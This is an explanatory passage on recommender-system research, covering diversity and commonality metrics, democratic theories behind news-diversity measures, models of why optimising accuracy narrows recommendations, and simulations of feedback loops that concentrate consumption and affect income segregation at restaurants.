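An earlier version of the measure appeared to conflict with accuracy. In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) ranked 20 sets of film recommendations by commonality and by NDCG, a standard accuracy measure that rewards a system for placing relevant items near the top. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was −0.45, so the more accurate systems tended to have lower commonality. The most accurate system scored very low on commonality, and random recommendations, the least accurate, scored much higher. This is probably because a random order gives every user some chance of seeing a neglected category, while a personalised order can rank it too low to be seen by anyone who has never chosen it.

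The 2023 paper changed how the measure combines categories and added music and books. The conflict with accuracy shrank for films and did not appear for music or books.

| Kendall's τ between commonality and… | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (NDCG) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Intra-list diversity, weighted by position | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Distance from the user's own history | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
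| Fairness of exposure between categories (one version) | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.65 |

Commonality and intra-list diversity ranked the systems in much the same way. The τ between them was 0.73 to 0.85, which means that, leaving ties aside, they agreed on which of two systems was better in about 87% to 93% of cases. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that commonality measures something that other metrics don't. This is true of its formula, because a product can't hide a neglected user the way an average can. Commonality may add more information when a system treats its users very unequally.

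Commonality also has not been tested against outcomes in people. A company can check whether clicks predict subscriptions, but Ferraro and colleagues say they have no similar later outcome to compare with commonality. Nobody has shown that people served by a system with high commonality know more about the promoted categories, let alone that they respect other cultures more.

### Five measures for news and the theories behind them

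The right amount of overlap in the news that different readers see depends on what news is for. The legal scholar Natali Helberger set out four theories of democracy that imply different answers, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues developed measures based on those theories.

In the liberal theory, citizens know best what they need, so a recommender should follow their tastes and help them specialise. Someone may read mainly about celebrities, as long as that is their own choice and they hear about major matters such as elections. In the participatory theory, citizens should play an active part in public life, so a recommender should inform them all about the important issues, at a level of difficulty that suits them. In the deliberative theory, a recommender should support reasoned debate by giving competing opinions equal space in a neutral tone. In the critical theory, calm, balanced debate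 can hide injustice, so a recommender should give prominence to marginalised people and include angry voices.

Five measures express these differences:

- **Calibration** compares the recommended articles with the reader's history, as before, but by reading difficulty as well as by topic.
- **Fragmentation** compares the news stories that different readers get. A story here means a set of articles about the same event.
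- **Activation** compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all available articles. Joy and fury count equally.
- **Representation** compares the mix of viewpoints, such as mentions of political parties, with the mix in the available articles.
- **Alternative voices** compares how often people from minority and majority groups appear with how often they appear in the available articles.

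Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put all five on the same scale. Each measure compares two mixes, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two mixes, and KL is the divergence that Steck used for calibration. RADio takes the square root, which is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It also weights the article in position r by 1/r, because readers often stop near the top. In a list of three articles, the first therefore makes up 55% of the mix instead of 33%.

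The table shows which scores each theory calls for. A dash means that the theory has no target for that measure.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion to the supply | Equal | Inverse of the supply |
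| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A low calibration score means a close match, so a liberal editor would welcome a low topic score that a participatory editor would treat as a failure.

Fragmentation is the only one of the five that compares readers with one another, based on the news stories they are shown. If the three genres in the film example were three news stories and the nine films were nine articles, fragmentation would be 0 for Systems A and C and 1 for System B. System C is close to the participatory ideal, in which people may read different articles but learn about the same topics. The Jaccard index for articles would be the same for Systems B and C.

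The 2020 version of fragmentation was 1 minus the rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two lists share at each depth and gives more weight to the top. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) also uses this formula and averages the result over all pairs of users. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so RADio uses a random sample of pairs. Both approaches need software to group articles by story first. If the software splits one event into several stories, readers will look more divided than they are.

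Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tried the measures on records from MSN News, using four neural recommenders, a popularity ranking and a random order. Fragmentation was between 0.88 and 0.90 for the neural recommenders, 0.89 for the popularity ranking and 0.94 for the random order. The researchers could only reorder the articles that MSN had already shown to each person, so much of the difference between readers, even under the popularity ranking, probably came from MSN's own selection.

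The random order scored highest on every measure. The researchers reject it as the best choice for a critical editor, even though it best fits that editor's goals in the table above, which are high activation and alternative voices. They suggest designing a recommender for the purpose instead.

### When fragmentation and alternative voices diverge

Low fragmentation doesn't guarantee that minority voices are heard. If every reader gets the same three stories, all featuring only government ministers, fragmentation is 0 but minority voices are absent. If each reader gets a story about a different minority group, those voices are plentiful, but fragmentation is 1 because no two readers share a story. A participatory editor could not accept this division, but a critical editor might accept it for the sake of the coverage, though the 2020 paper's text calls for low fragmentation under the critical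 theory as well.

Scores for fragmentation and alternative voices can vary separately. In Heitz and colleagues' results on a Danish news dataset, two recommenders had almost the same fragmentation, 0.42 and 0.44, but their scores for alternative voices were 0.04 and 0.10.

It is harder to tell which of those two gave minorities more space, because the divergence measures how far a list differs from the available articles but not in which direction. If minority voices make up 20% of the mentions in the available articles, a list with no minority voices scores 0.33 for alternative voices, and so does a list in which they make up 57% of the mentions. The 2020 formula distinguished the two cases by dividing the minority's rate of selection by the majority's, which gives 0 for the first list and about 5.3 for the second. RADio puts its five measures on a common scale, but its scores no longer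 show whether minorities are over- or under-represented.

Researchers have interpreted these scores in opposite ways. In Vrijenhoek and colleagues' table, a high score is the goal under the critical theory. Heitz and colleagues treat 0 as the ideal and credit the recommender that scored 0.04 with giving minority positions the most exposure. A score that low means the recommender's mix was close to the mix in the available articles. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) cautions that the scores are not good or bad in themselves. It also uses the name "alternative voices" for a different calculation, which compares the frames of the recommended articles (the angles from which they present an issue) with those in the reader's history.

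### Who decides the categories?

All these measures require someone to sort items or people into groups. In the 2024 tests, a person counted as a minority voice if the software could not find a Wikipedia page for them. That rule counts a shopkeeper from the majority population who comments on parking charges as a minority voice, but not a well-known politician from an ethnic minority. The researchers call the rule heavily oversimplified. Even with a perfect list of minority groups, the measure would still count mentions in articles that bring people up only to disparage them.

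Political categories raise similar problems. Like entropy, the divergence ignores how different the categories are, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one. Heitz and colleagues group parties into government, opposition and others, which puts a far-left and a far-right party in the same group whenever both are in opposition.

Calibration scores also depend on how detailed the categories are. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues measured calibration with MSN's subcategories, such as American football, instead of broad categories, such as sport, the average divergence rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 for the same recommendations.

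Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose the categories, guided by communities that know the music, films or books. They expect the choices to change as those communities argue about them. But in their own experiments, the researchers chose the categories themselves from the labels in their datasets. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would let each news organisation choose its own democratic theory. Its editors, engineers and managers would decide together which feature to measure, what to compare it with and whether the difference should be large or small.

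That arrangement lets an organisation assess itself. Comparing recommendations with the available articles can't reveal a bias in the articles themselves, so a newspaper that never quotes trade unions could get a perfect score for representation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using an outside standard, such as other publishers' output or political parties' shares of seats. They also warn that organisations could adopt the measures as an empty gesture, and that outsiders could learn to exploit them to promote their own content. The 2020 paper argues that anyone running a recommender that favours some voices over others should disclose its criteria and methods and let outsiders audit them.

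## Why does aiming for accuracy produce similar recommendations?

Engineers usually train and test recommenders for accuracy, or how well they predict what a user will choose. A typical test hides part of a user's history, has the system make recommendations from the rest, and counts how many hidden items it recommends. Steck, the Netflix researcher who proposed calibration, used a simple case to show how aiming for accuracy can fill a list with one genre.

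Suppose Dana has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and a system that knows only these totals must guess the genre of her next film. If it always guesses romance, it will be right 70% of the time. If it guesses romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, it will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The most accurate list of ten films is therefore ten romances, even though 30% of the films Dana has watched are action.

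Knowing more about individual films may not change this. The chance that Dana plays a particular film is the chance that she picks its genre multiplied by the chance that she then picks that film. Using MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, Steck estimated that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be picked as the tenth most popular. But Dana picks romance 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as often as action. If the top film in each genre is equally popular within that genre, the tenth romance is slightly more likely to be played than the most popular action film, and all ten places go to romances. For someone whose viewing is 65% romance, the ratio is only 1.86, so this small difference in taste is enough to put the top action film on the list.

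The data in this example fairly record what Dana watched, so the imbalance comes from ranking films by how likely Dana is to watch each one. Steck notes that a system could instead draw a genre at random in Dana's proportions and then draw a film from that genre, which would keep the balance but lower the accuracy. When two people share an account, ranking can also crowd out the favourite genres of the one who watches less.

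### Choosing one film from ten

An accuracy count includes every film on the list that Dana would like, but she will probably watch only one tonight. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) built a model around this limit, which they call a consumption constraint.

In the model, a user wants exactly one type of item on each occasion, which is type t with probability p(t). Items of that type have random values, and all other items are worth 0. The recommender has the probabilities and the distribution of values, but not the value of any particular item. It recommends n items, and the user consumes the best k of them.

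Suppose the system recommends ten films to Dana, who wants a romance on 70% of nights and an action film on the other 30%. The values of films in the genre she wants follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most are mediocre and a few are very good. Each romance then has an expected value of 0.7 and each action film 0.3. Ten romances have a total expected value of 7.0, while seven romances and three action films have 4.9 + 0.9 = 5.8.

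The order reverses if only the best film counts. The expected value of the best of *a* films is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*, which is 2.929 for ten films, 2.593 for seven and 1.833 for three. Ten romances give Dana 2.929 on romance nights and nothing on action nights, an average of 0.7 × 2.929, or about 2.05. The mixed list gives her 0.7 × 2.593 + 0.3 × 1.833, or about 2.37.

| Romances and action films | Expected total of all ten | Expected value of the best one |
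|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.6 | 2.28 |
| 8 and 2 | 6.2 | 2.35 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 6 and 4 | 5.4 | 2.34 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 |

The cause is diminishing returns. On a romance night, the first romance on the list adds 1 to the expected value of the best film, the second adds 1/2 and the tenth adds only 1/10, because it helps only if it beats the other nine. Averaged over all nights, the tenth romance adds 0.07, whereas a first action film would add 0.3. Replacing romances with action films raises the best film's expected value until the list has seven romances and three action films, when the last film in each genre adds 0.1. The films' total expected value has no diminishing returns, since every romance adds 0.7 however many are already on the list.

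The best list therefore matches Dana's history, as Steck wanted, although nothing in the model rewards calibration or variety for its own sake.

The best split depends on how many of the recommended films Dana watches. Seven and three is still best if she watches the best two or three films. If she watches four, the best split is nine and one, and if she watches five or more, it is ten romances. The model therefore gives less reason for variety when a service plays most of what it recommends, as in a music playlist. Peng and colleagues warn against concluding that such lists should be homogeneous, because people may want variety for reasons the model leaves out.

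### How much variety is best?

Diminishing returns set in faster for some distributions of value than for others. Peng and colleagues describe the best mix with a single number, γ (gamma), which sets the share of the list that goes to each type:

share of type t = p(t)^γ ÷ (sum of p(i)^γ over all types)

When γ is 0, every type gets an equal share. When γ is 1, the shares match the user's probabilities, and as γ grows further, the favourite type's share approaches 100%. The table shows the best mix for Dana when the list is long and she watches only a fixed number of films from it.

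| Values of films in the wanted genre | γ | Romances on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Each film either satisfies or doesn't, with equal chances | 0 | 50% |
| Any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.5 | 60% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 3) | 1.5 | 78% |
| Heavier-tailed (Pareto, α = 2) | 2 | 84% |

If values have an upper limit, adding more romances soon brings little improvement. When any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the best of ten romances is already worth 0.91 on average, so more places should go to action films. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few films are worth far more than the rest, so adding romances continues to raise the expected value of the best one substantially. With a Pareto distribution and α = 2, quadrupling the number of romances roughly doubles that value. If Dana would trade a hundred decent films for one all-time favourite, the system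 should give more of the list to romances.

Peng and colleagues show what the right amount of variety depends on, but they did not estimate which distribution fits real films, songs or job candidates. So Netflix couldn't use their results alone to decide how many action films to put on Dana's home page.

The model also covers Steck's case in which the system knows that some films are more popular than others. Suppose a film's chance of satisfying Dana on the right night is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank in its genre, so that the fourth film has half the chance of the first. A long list is then 84% romance if it maximises the expected number of satisfying films, but evenly split if it maximises the chance of at least one.

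### Why shops stock more ice cream than milk

The type of item that should get the most places in a list of recommendations is sometimes the one whose individual items are least likely to satisfy the user. Peng and colleagues point out that grocery shops give ice cream much more space than milk, although more customers buy milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, but people are particular about ice cream.

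Suppose 80% of shoppers want milk and 20% want ice cream. Each milk product has a 90% chance of satisfying a milk shopper, and each ice cream has a 20% chance of satisfying an ice cream shopper. Two milks leave only 1% of milk shoppers unsatisfied, but it takes about 21 ice creams to leave so few ice cream shoppers unsatisfied. If the shop has room for 20 products, it satisfies the most people with 3 milks and 17 ice creams. About 0.5% of all shoppers are then unsatisfied, compared with 20% if the shop stocks only milk.

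For long lists, if q(t) is the chance that an item of type t satisfies someone who wants that type, the best share of type t is proportional to

1 ÷ log(1/(1 − q(t)))

This formula does not include the popularity of each type, but popularity matters when space is short. A shop with room for only three products should stock two milks and one ice cream.

The same reasoning applies to a recommender that predicts one genre well and another badly. If it can easily find a thriller that Dana will enjoy but predicts her taste in comedy badly, it should offer her more comedies. An accuracy count would favour more thrillers, because it rewards whichever type has the highest p(t) × q(t).

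### Testing the assumptions

Some nights Dana might be happy with either genre. Peng and colleagues show that this doesn't change the best split in a simple version with two genres, equal chances of success for every film and one film watched. On those nights, any split works equally well, so the best split depends only on the nights when Dana wants one genre in particular. Peng and colleagues leave more complicated versions to future work.

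The model also assumes that whether Dana likes one film in a genre is independent of whether she likes another. But if she dislikes one slow period romance, she may well dislike the next, so a second one adds less than the model implies. This strengthens the case for variety, but that variety could come from different kinds of romance instead of more action films.

Many of the theorems describe lists that grow without limit, but people may look at only a few items. Suppose each film in the genre Dana wants has a 40% chance of satisfying her. The best list of any length then has about two more romances than action films, so a list of ten has 6 and 4, and a list of a hundred has 51 and 49. The theorem's even split therefore describes the long list well but not the short one. For someone who wants romance 90% of the time, the best list of ten has seven romances, and the best list of five has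 only romances.

The ten-film example treats the probabilities as known, but a real system has to estimate how often Dana wants each genre. Moderate errors do little harm in the example, because one romance too many or too few lowers the value of the best film by only about 1%. Leaving out action lowers it by 13%. Errors therefore do the most harm when they make the system drop a genre. These errors are also hard to notice, because Dana can't choose action films she is never shown.

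Dana may not know her own probabilities either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models a consumer who discovers her preferences by trying what a provider offers. In this model, some patterns of consumption prevent her from learning what she likes. If Dana has never seen a documentary, the probability for documentaries based on her history is 0, so Peng and colleagues' model would never recommend one.

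### Tastes that change with exposure

People's tastes also change as they hear, watch and read more. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026), Knight describes a model of this process, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had argued in 1988 that experience of a good can make a person enjoy it more. In their model more familiarity is always better, but Knight assumes that enjoyment rises with the first exposures to a style, peaks, and then falls as the style goes stale.

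Suppose each song in a familiar style gives a listener 6 points of enjoyment. The first song in an unfamiliar style gives 2 points, and each later song gives one point more than the one before, up to 8. The new style averages 3 points over the first three songs, so a platform that compares the two styles at that point will drop the new one. If the platform kept recommending the new style, the listener's total enjoyment from it would exceed that from the same number of familiar songs at the eleventh song, by 67 points to 66.

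A platform can make this mistake even if it understands how familiarity works, because it judges results too soon. According to Knight, platforms generally run A/B tests for weeks or months, while tastes in a genre develop over years or decades.

A platform can also treat familiarity as quality, taking a weak response to an unfamiliar style as proof that the style is bad and a strong response to a familiar one as proof that it is good. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that such a platform eventually stops trying new things in Knight's model. It may also alternate between two poor choices, playing a good item until the user is sick of it and a worse one just often enough to confirm that it is worse. It never learns that the user would enjoy the good item again after a break. Its predictions can still be very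 accurate, because its recommendations keep producing the responses it predicts.

Knight finds that moderate prediction errors can improve users' long-term enjoyment. Errors expose users to unfamiliar styles they may come to like and give them a break from their favourites. Too much error makes users worse off, because the system stops using the information it has about them.

The errors help because they partly offset another fault: the platform plans over too short a period or misunderstands its own influence. This doesn't mean that platforms should want worse predictions. They could add variety deliberately, as Salvador (2026) observes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*. If staleness is the only problem, a regular rotation may solve it. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) analyses a person who enjoys an activity less the more often they do it, and finds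 that the best plan is to repeat a fixed cycle of activities. Knight recommends longer evaluations, tracking how familiar each user is with a style, and more exploration than a single A/B test would justify.

Knight tested the model with simulations rather than listener data. As the main example, Knight argues that if an engagement-driven recommender had controlled all music discovery in 1978, it would have dropped hip-hop after weak early results. But people also held hip-hop back. By Knight's own account, Black radio stations kept their distance from the genre for years, and it began at parties that no broadcaster controlled. The example is therefore better evidence against giving any one gatekeeper control of discovery than against algorithms in particular.

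A direct test would compare how quickly people tire of playlists chosen by algorithms and those chosen by human editors. Knight's model predicts that they will tire of the algorithmic ones sooner. Dolan notes that following a full cycle of taste would take years, which is generally impractical for technology companies.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and diversity?

Many papers treat accuracy and diversity as competing goals, and designers often add diversity as a separate goal. Researchers have long suspected that accuracy is an incomplete measure. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach cite a 2006 warning that "being accurate is not enough", because accurate recommendations can be boring.

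Part of the trade-off comes from how researchers measure accuracy. When Dana's list changes from ten romances to seven romances and three action films, the expected total falls by 17%, but the expected value of the film she watches rises by 15%. The change is a loss if researchers count every film she might like, but a gain if they measure whether she found something good to watch.

Some conflict remains even with the better measure. An even split is worse for Dana than a seven-to-three split when values are exponential, and a film from a genre she never wants takes up a place without adding anything. Peng and colleagues claim only that the choice of metric partly explains the trade-off.

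The two models also differ in how better predictions affect the need for variety. In Peng and colleagues' model, variety helps because the system doesn't know what Dana wants tonight. If it knew she wanted a romance, it should show her only romances, and if it knew which one, a single recommendation would be enough. In Knight's model, a platform that plans only for the short term can do more harm as its predictions become more precise, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that introduce people to new styles. Better predictions may therefore increase the need for variety over several years.

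Both models leave out fairness to the people who make or supply the items, which matters most when the items are job candidates. They also largely omit similarity between users, since everyone with Dana's tastes could get the same ten films. Greater accuracy may reduce this similarity. In an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that a better recommender shifted plays from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The paper attributes this to the system learning more from limited data about each person, so that it relies less on what is popular with everyone.

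## What happens when a recommender learns from choices it has influenced?

A recommender that favours popular items can also make items popular, because people choose from what it shows them and it then learns from their choices. Suppose a music service has two equally good songs and, by luck, six of the first ten listeners play Song A and four play Song B. The service then puts Song A at the top of everyone's screen. Many people play the first song they see, so 70 of the next 100 listeners play Song A and 30 play Song B, bringing the totals to 76 and 34. When engineers retrain the model on these plays, Song A looks more than twice as appealing as Song B, so it stays at the top.

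If the service had shown the songs in random order, each would have got about 50 of those 100 plays. The log is accurate, but it doesn't show how many of a song's plays were due to its position. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items more than people's tastes justify.

### Early models of the loop

In the 2000s, some people believed that recommenders would help shoppers discover obscure products, and others that they would make bestsellers sell even better. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that they could both be right. Common recommenders suggest products based on past sales and ratings, so they can't suggest a product with little history, even to people who would like it. Popular products therefore become more popular and unpopular ones less so, and some shoppers never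 find the product that would have suited them best. But each shopper may still discover new products, because the recommender can steer everyone to the same products, including people who didn't know about them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each play ten songs a week. Ana plays only one folk singer, Ben only one rapper and Clara only one pianist. A recommender suggests the folk singer to all three, and Ben and Clara switch half their plays to the folk singer. Ben and Clara's individual diversity has risen, because each now hears two artists instead of one. But the folk singer gets 20 of the 30 plays, and the Gini coefficient across the three artists rises from 0 to 0.33. Researchers now call this pattern, more variety for each person but less variety overall, the diversity paradox. Fleder and Hosanagar did not think it was inevitable, since basic design choices changed the outcome in their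 models.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) studied what happens when a platform repeatedly retrains on such data. Their term for the problem with the two songs' play counts is algorithmic confounding. The data mix what people like with what the system showed them, but the platform treats all of it as evidence of taste.

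Their simulation had 100 users, and ten new items appeared in each round. Every user had a fixed utility, or benefit, from each item and picked one item per round. The order of the recommendations affected the choice, so the item in second place had to look 1.74 times as good as the item in first place to be chosen, and the item in tenth place 6.3 times as good. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an "ideal" one, which ranked items by each user's true utility.

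Some similarity between users' choices is desirable, because a perfect recommender would lead two people with the same taste to many of the same items. Chaney and colleagues therefore paired each user with the user whom the system considered most similar, measured the overlap between their choices with the Jaccard index, and subtracted the overlap that the same pair had under ideal recommendations. When they trained each recommender only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained in every round, overlap stayed above the ideal under all four recommenders and continued to grow, without a matching gain in utility. Randomly paired users also had more overlap than under ideal recommendations, especially when the recommender ranked items by popularity.

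Users who overlapped most with their nearest neighbour generally got the least utility compared with the ideal. This doesn't prove that the overlap made them worse off, because unusual tastes may both make people hard to serve and lead them to end up with other people's favourites. The simulated users also knew, on average, 98% of an item's utility in advance, so they had little need of recommendations to find good items. This limits how much utility any recommender could have added.

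Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender, where the original had averaged ten runs. They found the same pattern, with much more excess overlap under repeated training. But the result depends on how the researchers pair the users. In *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the same team reported that they had at first paired users by their true tastes instead of the system's estimate of those tastes. This changed only one line of code out of hundreds, but when users were paired by true tastes, two of the recommenders made them less alike than the ideal one did.

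Both ways of pairing users are valid. The system gives similar lists to users whose estimated tastes are similar, so pairing by those estimates tends to select users whose lists overlap heavily. Pairing by true taste shows whether people with similar tastes end up with the same items. The findings are compatible if an imperfect recommender misses some of what like-minded people have in common and also overestimates the similarity between people whose tastes differ.

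### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Newer simulations start from records of real behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020, which US customers had volunteered for research, and listening histories from the music site Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. Removing irregular users left 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items from Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists from Last.fm. The Amazon items seem to be types of product, since the examples include "coffee" and "electrical outlet", so two shoppers who buy different brands of coffee would count as having bought the same item.

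The researchers used the first six months of data to train, tune and test eight recommenders. They then simulated 24 monthly rounds and retrained each recommender after every round. Each day, a simulated shopper bought as many items as the real shopper had bought that day. The chance that a purchase came from the shopper's list of 20 recommendations, called the adoption rate, was set at 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. The shopper chose all other purchases from a set of candidates made up of 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items the shopper had often bought before, and 20% random items new to the shopper.

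On Amazon, following recommendations usually concentrated purchases. Under a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient after 24 rounds was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. Raising adoption of recommendations from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. Shoppers also became more alike, as the average Jaccard index between them more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption under SpectralCF and two other models, BPR and DCN-V2.

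In tests before the simulation, the recommendations of these three models, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, already covered only 2%, 4% and 7% of the Amazon catalogue, while those of the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. Much of the concentration may therefore come from this initial narrowness, and only some of it from retraining on the results. Barlacchi and colleagues report no runs without retraining, so we can't tell how much each contributed. High accuracy didn't require concentrated recommendations, since SGL, the model with the highest coverage, also scored best on the accuracy measure NDCG.

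The effects on Last.fm were milder. The collective Gini coefficient changed little with adoption, and overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%. Under ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, overlap fell slightly. Listeners start with less in common when they can choose from thousands of artists. The most popular artists gained extra plays mostly from their existing listeners and attracted almost no new ones.

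### Did each person's consumption narrow?

Barlacchi and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient for each user, which measures how evenly that user's purchases or plays are spread across the items in their history. A high value means a few favourites dominate. At the end of the simulation, this individual Gini was generally lower when users followed more recommendations, especially on Last.fm. This looks like the diversity paradox, since each user's choices became more varied while, on Amazon, choices overall became more concentrated.

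The researchers argue that the gain in individual variety is illusory. At any fixed adoption rate, the individual Gini rose throughout the 24 rounds, in both datasets and under every recommender. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

But the individual Gini also rose at an adoption rate of 0%, when nobody followed any recommendations, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. A likely explanation is the rule for choosing without a recommender. It draws 80% of its candidates from items that are already popular or that the person already buys, so past purchases make further purchases of the same items more likely. Longer purchase histories also tend to be less even. Someone's first ten purchases may all be different, which gives a Gini of 0, but after two years they will have bought their weekly coffee many more times than most other items.

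Comparing people who follow recommendations at different rates in the same month is a better test of what recommendations do. Those who followed more recommendations mostly had more evenly spread consumption, so the simulation gives little reason to blame recommendations for the decline.

The individual Gini is also a poor measure of variety, because it counts only items the person has already consumed. Suppose Clara has bought coffee ten times and tea ten times, and nothing else. Her Gini is 0, the score for maximum diversity. If she then buys eight new products once each, she has bought five times as many kinds of product, but her Gini rises to 0.51 because her purchases are spread less evenly across them.

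The individual Gini can also show a gain in diversity when users are not exploring. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini, but almost the same people listened to each artist as before. Barlacchi and colleagues say that listeners had only redistributed their attention among artists they already knew.

### Variety within people and difference between them

Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by placing every item on a numerical scale of genre. A person's average position shows which genre they mostly consume, and the variance around that average shows how widely their choices vary. Within-user diversity is the average of these variances over all users. Between-user diversity is the variance of the users' average positions.

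Suppose Ana watches films at −12 and −8 on the scale, and Ben watches films at 8 and 12. Their averages are −10 and 10, so between-user diversity is 100, while within-user diversity is 4. After a year of recommendations, Ana watches films at −4 and 0, and Ben watches films at 0 and 4. Between-user diversity has fallen to 4, but within-user diversity is still 4. Anwar and colleagues measure the filter bubble as between-user diversity divided by within-user diversity, which drops from 25 to 1.

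In a simulation of 1,000 users, recommendations based on past consumption moved people with unusual tastes furthest towards the middle. In the model, an item is worth its quality minus its distance from the user's favourite genre. If Clara's favourite genre is at 20, a film at 18 with a quality of 100 is worth 98 to her, and a film at 0 with a quality of 110 is worth only 90. But most users' tastes lie near 0, so the second film gets far more plays. Clara can't observe quality or genre exactly, and the play count makes the second film look better for her than it is, so she watches it and adds another play.

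Two other recommenders show that this result depends on what information people get. One showed users the exact genre and quality of every item, but no play counts. Users could find good items close to their own tastes, so each person's range was narrower and people differed more from one another than without recommendations. The other compared an item's plays only with those of items in the same genre, so a well-liked jazz album no longer competed with pop hits. Each person's range became much wider, though people's averages also moved closer together.

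### Restaurants that disappear from the data

Unlike a song, a restaurant can serve only so many people at once, and its customers share the room. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used six months of phone location data from 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area and repeated each person's schedule to simulate about three years. People went out to eat at the same times as in the data, but where they went depended on the recommender, which offered up to 20 places within reach that still had room. The researchers retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits.

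They also ran each recommender without retraining, which Barlacchi and colleagues did not do. After more than two and a half years with retraining, 21% to 71% of the restaurants and other food venues had no recent visits from the simulated residents, depending on the area and the recommender, compared with 5% to 30% without retraining. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, so the system permanently stops recommending it.

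Weng and colleagues also measured how much people of different incomes mixed. They divided residents into four equal groups by the income of their home neighbourhood and calculated how much of the company a person had at restaurants came from each group:

S = ⅔ × (sum over the four groups of |group's share − ¼|)

S is 0 if a person meets all groups in equal shares and 1 if they meet only one. Someone whose company is split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among the four groups has an S of 0.27, close to the average of 0.29 in the real Boston data. The table gives the results for Boston.

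| How the recommender ranks venues | Accuracy (NDCG) | Income segregation (S) | Unvisited, with retraining | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own most frequent choices | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% | 15% |
| Similarity to venues the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% | 5% |
| Choices of similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% | 19% |
| Where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% | 12% |

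The most accurate recommender sends people back to their usual places. It predicts well because people tend to repeat their visits, but across the four areas it left them 15% to 21% more segregated by income than they really were. People from the poorest neighbourhoods were already the most segregated, and in Boston their segregation (S) rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

The last two recommenders in the table reduced segregation by sending people from all income groups to the same restaurants. The overlap between people's visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times as high as in the real data. Greater user homogenisation therefore came with more social mixing, in the sense that rich and poor people ate in the same restaurants, but the simulation can't show whether they spoke to each other. Many other restaurants lost their customers as a result, especially in quieter and poorer neighbourhoods.

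This downside may be avoidable. In Boston, a neural recommender called LightGCN had almost the same segregation score as the recommender based on similar people, but it left 18% of venues unvisited, compared with 62% for the other recommender.

Weng and colleagues then tried re-ranking, which reorders the candidates after the system has scored them. Their method blends each venue's original score with a bonus that shrinks as its number of recent visitors grows:

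new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus

Both parts run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. In Boston, the researchers chose the largest λ tested that reduced accuracy by no more than 15%. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three of the four recommenders and rose by 1% under the other. A personalised method, which matched each person's past share of less popular venues, had much less effect, changing the number of unvisited venues by between −9% and +1%. Most people have visited few less popular venues, so matching their history brings in few new ones. Calibrating recommendations to a person's past has the same weakness when it is used to reduce popularity bias.

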